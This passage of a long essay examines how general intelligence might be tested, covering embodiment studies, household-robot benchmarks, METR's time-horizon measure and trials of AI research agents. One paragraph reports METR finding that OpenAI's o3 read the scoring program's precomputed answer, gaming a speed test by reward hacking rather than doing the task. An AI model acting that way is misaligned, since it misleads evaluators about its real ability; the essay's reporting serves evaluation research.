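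In eight experiments, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people, though with some variability. They also shared a common bias, which is to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is unless that position would be physically awkward. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation, but here it appeared in people who had no arm movements to simulate.

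Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed part of their conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). They added three participants to the original five and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. An actress mimed 20 arm actions, such as playing the guitar, in clips that got longer step by step until the viewer recognised the action. The median was 4.3 steps for people born without arms and 4.7 for the comparison group, so those born without arms needed no more information than the others.

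The harder test showed only 12 moving dots, placed mainly on an actor's joints. The seven participants who had legs scored a median of 18 out of 20 for actions that didn't depend on the arms but only 10 for arm actions. The comparison group's medians were 17 and 14. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. Everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from the dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that motor simulation helps when the picture is poor, much as lip-reading helps people follow speech in a noisy room.

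The group had only eight members, and they differed a lot. One had typical hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, while three had no arms. The eight may also have developed unusually good visual recognition to compensate, although Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt this. They point to a patient known as J.R., who gradually lost control of movement as brain tissue wasted away. Over three years, J.R. continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

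The body plays a larger part in another task, in which people look at a picture of a rotated hand and say whether it is a left or a right one. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people take longer when the position would be hard for their own hand to reach, as if they were imagining turning it. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people, but people who had lost a hand later did not. So having had a hand may matter more than still having one, which favours the development thesis over the machinery thesis. However, the people born with one hand had also never seen the missing hand from their own point of view, so the difference may be partly visual.

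### The sentence effect that did not replicate

The machinery thesis also predicts that if people understand a sentence partly by simulating what it describes, the simulation should interfere with their real movements. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported such an effect in 2002. *Sentence-based mental simulations* describes how people were faster to judge that sentences such as "Courtney handed you the notebook" were sensible when they answered by moving a hand towards themselves. For "You handed Courtney the notebook", they were faster when moving the hand away.

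Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the result in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Both original researchers, Glenberg and Kaschak, took part. The study had 18 laboratories and more than 1,000 participants, enough to detect even a small effect, and the average effect was close to zero.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* reports that the results in almost every laboratory had two peaks, one on the side that the theory predicts and one on the opposite side. If half the participants gained 30 milliseconds and half lost 30, the average would be zero even though the sentences affected everyone. The procedure may have contributed to this pattern, because participants heard the sentences, had to decide each time whether to respond, and were told on each trial which way to move. But the theory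 predicted a gain, so an explanation for the losses proposed after the results were known would have to be tested separately.

Even a reliable effect might not have shown much about understanding. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that participants may be reacting to the last few words, such as "to you", rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence. And an effect of a few milliseconds could show that movement and language influence each other without showing that people must move, or be able to move, to understand a sentence about someone handing over a notebook.

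### Colour without sight

People born blind know a lot about colours, and they must have learned it from other people. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can work out what causes things to have particular colours. Marina Bedny and colleagues also asked blind and sighted adults to judge how close words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning, and *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* calls the two groups' answers virtually indistinguishable.

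*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, however, reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of things like bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. People have a reason to mention that stop signs are red but rarely mention the colour of a stapler.

People can also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups. In a study by Kim and colleagues, both blind and sighted people judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Most cows weigh more than most bears, so an answer that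 matches sighted people's judgments is not always correct.

In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

So the machinery thesis is wrong if it means that understanding an action or a colour requires the matching limb or sense. But everyone in these studies has a living body. A person born blind feels the sun and peels bananas, and a woman born without arms gets hungry, keeps her balance and can hurt herself. Each may use the rest of their body to make sense of what they lack. Nobody can study a person who never had a body, so the human evidence can't refute the claim that intelligence needs *some* body, or the enactive claim that it requires having to keep oneself alive.

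### What language models recover from text

A language model trained only on text is closer to the missing case because it has no senses, although people with bodies wrote the text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated in two large surveys, then compared the models' ratings with the human ones.

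- The match was closest for features that don't belong to any one sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is.
- It was weaker for sensory features, meaning how far people experience the thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell.
- It was weakest for motor features, meaning how far people experience the thing through actions of the hands, feet, mouth or other parts of the body.

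A model can learn from text that flowers are pleasant, because writers often say so, but writers rarely mention pinching a stem between finger and thumb. They leave this out, as they do the stapler's colour, because everyone takes it for granted.

Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on features related to vision. This matters for the machinery thesis because those models had gained data but still had no living body or eyes of their own. Training models on recordings of movement and force might similarly shrink the gap in motor features, though the result for images doesn't show that it would.

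The newest models in the comparison were from the GPT-4 generation, which companies have since replaced, so the size of the gaps is out of date. The ratings also measure knowledge only indirectly. A person asked how much she experiences a flower with her hands can draw on her own habits, but a model has to predict the average person's answer. It could predict this badly and still answer correctly that a wet vase is slippery. A better test would include questions such as what happens if someone picks up a full vase by the rim. Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may need a body, and questions of this kind would show how much of it can be learned from text.

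### Three proposed tests of bodily skill

Testing the skill thesis requires a machine to do something physical. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, doubted that a machine would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Ben Goertzel turned this task into a test and also proposed the robot student test. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the most elaborate proposal, which is named after a Chinese word for "general".

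| Test | What the machine has to do | Bodily skill needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Enter an ordinary house, find the coffee, mug and machine, and make a cup | A lot | Covers one kind of task |
| Robot student test | Enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree | Depends on the degree | Mixes bodily skill with years of study |
| Tong test | Handle an endless supply of physical and social situations in a simulated world | Control of a virtual body | Mixes ability with good values |

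The coffee test is easy to understand, but its original form doesn't specify how many houses the robot must visit, and one success could be luck. Suppose the robot must succeed at least 90% of the time. A robot with a success rate of only 90% would get through 28 houses in a row about 5.2% of the time and 29 about 4.7% of the time. To keep the chance of such a lucky run below 5%, researchers would therefore need 29 successes in a row, preferably in houses not used for training.

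The robot student test requires very little bodily skill for a philosophy degree and a great deal for a dentistry degree. Students with severe paralysis also earn degrees, usually with help from people and equipment, so a fair version of the test would have to give the machine similar help, which would remove much of the physical requirement.

Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of sets, *T* = (φ_initial, φ_target). The first set contains all the situations in which the task can start, and the second contains all those that count as finishing it. A situation belongs to a set if certain of its features have the required values. For making coffee, the target might be that a mug on the table contains coffee, however it got there. Defining tasks this way lets a computer create and mark new ones automatically. The features can also describe what somebody believes, such as where a visitor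 thinks the sugar is, so the same definition covers social tasks.

They want endless tasks, arguing that if *N* tasks are not enough for general intelligence, *N* + 1 aren't either. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. Any real test can use only a finite number of tasks. The better reason for generating new ones is that a machine can't memorise them.

They also expect the machine to find its own tasks and to have suitable values. It should notice a crying baby without being told to, and it shouldn't hand sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. The first expectation is relevant to general intelligence because nobody assigns the tasks in a real house. Whether the second is relevant depends on why the machine fails. A machine that doesn't know scissors are dangerous lacks knowledge, but one that knows and doesn't care has bad values and might still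 be very intelligent.

Their reason for requiring embodiment is mainly practical. They think AGI should serve human society, so it has to take part in human life. That is a good reason to build robots, but it doesn't make a body a criterion of intelligence. They also accept a virtual body as embodiment.

### Robots in homes

Robots have begun to work in houses they haven't seen before. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in the training data, where two-armed wheeled robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The company mainly scored the share of steps completed, which is more generous than counting finished jobs. In a related comparison, a model trained in about 100 other places did roughly as well as one trained in the test locations. An unfamiliar house may therefore be less of an obstacle than the physical work itself.

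The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks, many lasting several minutes, in realistic simulated homes. The winning entry scored 26% on a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, so its rate of complete success was lower. The challenge was easier than the coffee test in one way, because entrants knew the tasks in advance and could train on recordings of people doing them.

Robot makers have no common measure of skill, so a company's video of a tidy kitchen can't be compared with a score from a simulator. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) says the field still lacks agreement on its definition and main challenges. The 2025 figures for household robots may have little to do with the robots of a year or two later.

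### Passing on hands-on skill by text

Language models might have bodily skill in a weaker sense if they could coach a person through physical work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. One group could use language models, while the other had the internet but no models. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

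The 1.4-point difference could easily have arisen by chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points worse with models to 6 points better. The trial had little power to detect a moderate benefit because so few people finished in either group. If models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

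The trial does show that access to models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. The laser builders would have expected this, since nobody Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may be unable to describe it, and so cannot ask even an excellent adviser a useful question. Novices also need practice to develop manual skill, however good the advice they receive.

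The trial used models from mid-2025. Later models are stronger in many other respects and may give better advice, particularly if they can watch the work through a camera and interrupt. The trial therefore can't show how much hands-on skill text could ever convey. It also tested people who had help from models, not the models' own ability to control a body.

### Judgment or hardware

A robot that drops a cup may have misjudged the cup's weight or may have a weak gripper. Researchers can tell these causes apart by having a person control the same robot remotely, with the same cameras and time limit. If the person fails too, the robot's failure is weak evidence of poor judgment.

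The BEHAVIOR Challenge already allows a rough comparison between people and AI systems controlling the same simulated robot. Its organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of people completing the 50 tasks by operating the robot remotely. The robot's body was therefore good enough for every task, and the AI systems' low scores reflect how they used it. The recordings don't show how often the operators failed, so they can't provide a human success rate.

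A real robot's hardware can seriously limit its performance. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a home robot, while an employee of its maker, 1X, controlled it remotely. The robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The employee could presumably have done the same by hand in well under a minute, so most of the delay came from the robot and its controls.

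A fuller test would change the decision-maker and the body separately. The success rates below are invented.

| | Robot's body | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides** | 30% | 70% |
| **Person decides** | 60% | 95% |

When controlling the robot's body, the AI fails 70% of the time and the person fails 40%. Hardware could explain at most 40 percentage points of the AI's failure rate, so the other 30 must have some other cause. In the top right cell, a person carries out the AI's instructions, much as the novices in the Hong trial could choose to do. That result overstates the AI's ability, because the person will grip the cup properly without being told how.

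Remote control can put a human operator at a disadvantage. Fellous and colleagues note that there is always some delay between perceiving and acting, so an embodied system has to predict what will happen next. A remote connection adds more delay. The operator may also never have used the robot before, while the AI may have trained on it for thousands of hours. Both should get the same short practice on a robot that is new to them. How quickly they improve would also show how well each learns to use an unfamiliar body.

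The carpenter's skill is harder to divide up in this way. Her decision about the board depends on how it resists as she bends it, and what she has felt so far guides how she bends it. A robot without a sense of touch would deprive both the AI and the remote operator of that evidence. If both failed, the result would show only that nobody can judge a board by its springiness without feeling it. A fair test of judgment in this case requires a robot with force sensors and controls that let the operator feel the forces they measure.

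## Whether years-long research can be measured

The flatworm biologist's work is hard to test because a research programme is more than a very long task, and because her colleagues may still disagree after ten years about what she achieved. When a robot makes coffee, anyone can check the result within minutes.

### What a research programme demands

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the structure of such work in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970). Scientists in a programme share a *hard core* of assumptions. When a prediction fails, they keep these assumptions and revise the *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses around them. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away past failures.

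In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws and questioned the assumption that they knew all the planets. An unseen planet could explain the discrepancy, and calculations of its position led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both revisions looked reasonable at the time, and only later observations showed which was progressive.

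Lakatos's research programmes usually involve many scientists, but one biologist's work can have the same structure. Suppose her core assumption is that a chemical signal from the wound makes cells build a head. If she blocks one chemical and the head still grows, she can propose that another chemical carries the signal and test that. If she has explained away twelve failures this way, she should start to doubt the core assumption.

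Her work makes demands that a long task with fixed instructions does not:

- She has to choose problems, including the next one when an answer makes her old plan pointless.
- She has to keep results in memory, so that a failed experiment from her second year can explain an odd result in her sixth.
- She has to decide when to give up on a method, a question or the core assumption.
- She has to judge significance, because most unexpected results are errors or trivia and a few are discoveries.

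Giving up on a research idea is especially hard to judge as right or wrong. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurements, such as chlorine's weight of about 35.5, counted against him for most of the century. Chemists later discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Anyone who dropped Prout's idea in 1860 had good reasons to do so, even though it was partly right.

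Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that if scientists may wait for a failing programme to recover, they can always wait a little longer. Lakatos's standard is much better for judging past programmes than for deciding whether to continue a current one. A tester can still check whether a researcher noticed the evidence against her programme and whether her reasons for stopping or continuing were consistent with that evidence.

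### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The system itself may take much less time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

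1. METR writes software tasks (228 in its January 2026 version), each with instructions and a program that scores the answer.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times without help.
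4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length, and reads the horizon off the curve.

If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A larger *α* means a more capable system, and a larger *β* means success falls off faster as tasks get longer. Suppose *α* is 3.6 and *β* is 0.6. At 64 minutes, log₂ *t* is 6 and the right-hand side is zero, so the system has an even chance of success and its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

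*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's original plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short to measure them.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

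### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, about nine doublings short of a working year. How long these doublings would take depends on which trend continues.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 50% horizon reaches a working year in | 80% horizon reaches a working year in |
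|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024 | 20 months | 26 months |
| 4 months | Later estimates of the recent trend | 28 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 49 months | 63 months |

Counting from May 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working year between early 2028 and mid-2030. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, similarly extends METR's trend to 2,000 hours. It calls its dates an extrapolation, and its uncertainty ranges don't cover the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

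That uncertainty is large because METR had few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, so a working year is at least 250 times as long as most of them. Lee notes that even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

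Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that task length makes little difference to AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes between 16 hours and 2,000 hours.

The tasks also leave out most of what the biologist does. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every answer, no task involves other agents, few tasks require the system to ration a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. These conditions make a test easier to repeat, but a 2,000-hour task of this kind would be a very large programming job with a known goal, and a system could complete it without judging whether the goal was worthwhile.

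Automatic scoring also gives models a chance to cheat. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3, when told to write fast code for a calculation, looked up the answer that the scoring program had already computed. People can find tricks like this by reading the records of a one-hour run. After a year-long run they would have far more to read, and a trick in the second month could have affected everything after it.

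### What the curve shows about very long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

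*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*, so the model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. The model is roughly right but underestimates the gap.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. Every AI model's estimated failure rate fell as a task went on. If errors accumulate, an agent doing research should be more likely to fail in its second year than in its first. But if an agent that survives the early stages is likely to carry on, long research programmes are more feasible.

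Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't settle this, because the average failure rate may fall simply because tasks differ. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes within any task. Its average success falls from 73% at one hour to 58% at two, a relative loss of about 20% in an hour, but from 45% at four hours to 36% at eight, a relative loss of about 6% an hour. The loss slows because most of the remaining successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks.

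Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks because each is a coin toss, two runs will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, both runs will succeed half the time. Applied to METR's data, this method suggests that failure rates may even rise as a task goes on for five leading models in the original data set, but in the newer set the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. This interpretation also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to test that assumption, which seems unlikely to hold for a research programme.

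The estimated chance that a system can complete a task lasting a working year depends heavily on the type of curve used. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, METR's type of curve gives a 1.5% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, which is about a working year. The type Hamilton used, fitted to the same two points, gives about one chance in a billion. Ord reports that both types fit the existing data about equally well, so the time horizon is evidence about tasks that take hours but provides little evidence about tasks that take a year.

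### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on real research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

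OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

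Naam estimates from these figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because METR's engineers were new to each task, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Messier work could explain the remaining factor of about three. The comparison is rough, since researchers decide which tasks the agents get, but it is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's job.

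The same OpenAI report contains unusually direct evidence about who has the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea himself but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are employees' recollections, but they suggest that machines have begun to help revise hypotheses while people still direct the programme.

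Anthropic's research seems to have sped up too. METR spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant by researchers who remained in control. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it describes how fast people and models make progress together, so it can't show how a model would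 do in charge of the research.

### Agents with an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing research itself. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model's new data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. Members of the teams behind the papers set the questions and graded the results.

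They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including fixing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. They had also come up with hypotheses much like the human researchers'. They failed mainly at deciding what to do with the evidence.

The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five, when the first method gave some positive results. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often after small experiments that couldn't have settled the matter, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims. These changes made the papers more honest but, much like the revisions in a degenerating programme, led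 to no new predictions. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent.

Two rejections are a small sample. A system that succeeded 77% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. NeurIPS accepts around a quarter of its submissions, so two human papers picked at random would also both be rejected more often than not. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the very low scores, the records of what the agents did and a similar failure in a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol make the result more convincing than two rejections alone would. Both models are now out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan tests with newer ones.

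People chose the questions in this study, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find a good one. In its November update, METR went a little further by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. METR chose the subject, but the models had to decide what was worth measuring. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many designs by competent people the same judges would find useful.

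### Mathematical proofs and a disputed enzyme

The most impressive claims come from mathematics. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI's model proposed a solution; the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven prize problems in 2000. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The institute's rules require publication and about two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize, so accepting a proof can take years even if a machine finds it in days.

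In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that results without such proofs may contain errors. Lean can't check whether a result is significant, and if a mathematician needed ten hours to assess each manuscript, the whole set would take more than three and a half working years. Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Opinion: Is "superintelligence" near? Don't fall for AI companies' hype) that the summer's AI mathematics looked less novel once experts examined it. Their article predates the manuscripts, so it doesn't assess their novelty. A large collection of correct results would be strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it would be a research programme only if some results led the model to choose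 and revise later questions.

It can also be hard to separate an AI's contribution to research from that of the people it worked with. Reuters reported Anthropic's September announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, people had chosen the problem and done much of the work before Claude contributed. Claude may still have seen something they had missed. To find out, outside judges would need to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

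### Calendar time and working time

A company could run a thousand agents for two hours and call the total a working year. Whether that is equivalent to a year of research depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a project takes *T* hours for one agent, a fraction *s* must happen step by step, and *n* agents share the rest perfectly, the time it takes is:

*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

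Suppose *T* is 10,000 hours, or five working years, and a tenth of the work is sequential, with each step depending on earlier ones. A thousand agents would need about 1,009 hours, which is 42 days if they work around the clock. Adding more agents would save at most another nine hours, because they can't shorten the 1,000 hours of sequential work.

Biology has delays that no agent can remove. If a flatworm takes ten days to regrow a head and each experiment depends on the result of the last, 100 experiments take 1,000 days. A faster thinker might need fewer experiments, but the waiting itself requires no intelligence. Intelligence does not have to be slow, so in mathematics or programming, where nobody has to wait for an organism to grow, a machine might do years of human work in a few weeks.

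Running more copies of a model also helps less than it would if the copies were independent, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that splitting a long plan among agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. That claim depends on failure rates falling as an agent works through a task, which METR's curve can't show. Splitting a plan also works differently if each agent gets good notes from the previous one.

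Calendar time therefore shouldn't be part of a criterion for general intelligence. Working time is better but would still count the ten-year survey with a fixed plan. METR has also tried measuring cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. Cost includes those failures, whereas METR's task lengths average only the successful attempts. But the contest's goal never changes, so this measure doesn't test how well a system chooses problems either.

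Difficulty is not an adequate criterion, because someone may solve a very hard problem in a weekend without revising anything. Independence isn't enough either, because a program could work unsupervised for years on worthless questions. The most useful criterion would require independent work, a long chain of decisions in which later questions depend on earlier answers, and results about as good as a competent researcher's. A machine could meet this criterion whether the work took three weeks or three years.

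### A workable test

Computing is a good field for a first test because experiments are quick and a project can go through many rounds in three months. Testers could give twenty AI systems and twenty early-career researchers the same broad subject, budget and library, and let each choose a question. If half of the researchers and a fifth of the systems produced worthwhile work, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The test needs the researchers as a comparison because good people's projects often fail too. Twenty copies of one model would provide less evidence than twenty independent systems if the copies all made the same choices.

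Testers would have to give participants a reason to change course. They could warn everyone that some of the starting material might be wrong, include a plausible but false result in it, and see who finds the error and what they do next. They could also interrupt each project for a month, then have the systems resume in a new session with only their own notes and files, to test whether they had kept what they needed. Learning that changes the model itself is a separate ability, and systems without it should be allowed to rely on good notes instead.

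Reviewers should not know whether a person or a machine wrote a report. Editors could put all the reports into a common format, and reviewers could guess the authorship at the end to check whether it had stayed hidden. Each report needs more than one review. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions. They also warn that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and publicise the one that gets through, so developers should list every attempt publicly before starting it.

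The testers would need a full record of human help. In the Kirgis study, people helped by fixing a software fault, allowing an extra day and asking for clearer writing. Fixing the fault didn't improve the research, but a remark such as "have you considered that the question is wrong?" might supply the most important idea in the project. The log should record the content of each message as well as the number of messages, and the human researchers should have access to the same kinds of help.

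The same reviewers could look at the projects again two years later, when they would know which predictions had held up and whether anyone had built on the work. That would bring the test closer to Lakatos's standard, but by then the companies would have replaced the models. A ten-year test would make this problem worse, because its sponsors would have to either keep studying an obsolete model or change models halfway through. They could allow replacements as long as each new model took over only its predecessor's notes, roughly as a laboratory continues after its staff leave. The result would then apply to the succession of models rather than to any single one.

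## Whether there is one correct list of abilities

Even if testers could measure intuition, bodily skill and long research perfectly, they would still have to decide which of these a machine needs to count as generally intelligent, and people have chosen very differently. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. His list includes more physical tasks than the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, but no research.

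### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun argues that even humans don't have general intelligence. He thinks evolution adapted them to the problems their ancestors faced, and that their intelligence seems general to them because they rarely notice the problems they can't solve.

One of his arguments starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns to the brain. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting these patterns into two groups, such as "cat" and "not cat", because each pattern can go in either group. A brain has roughly 10^14 connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each connection, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, and together they can hold at most that many rules. The exponent for brains has 16 digits, while the exponent for possible rules has more than 300,000,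 so people can learn almost none of the possible rules.

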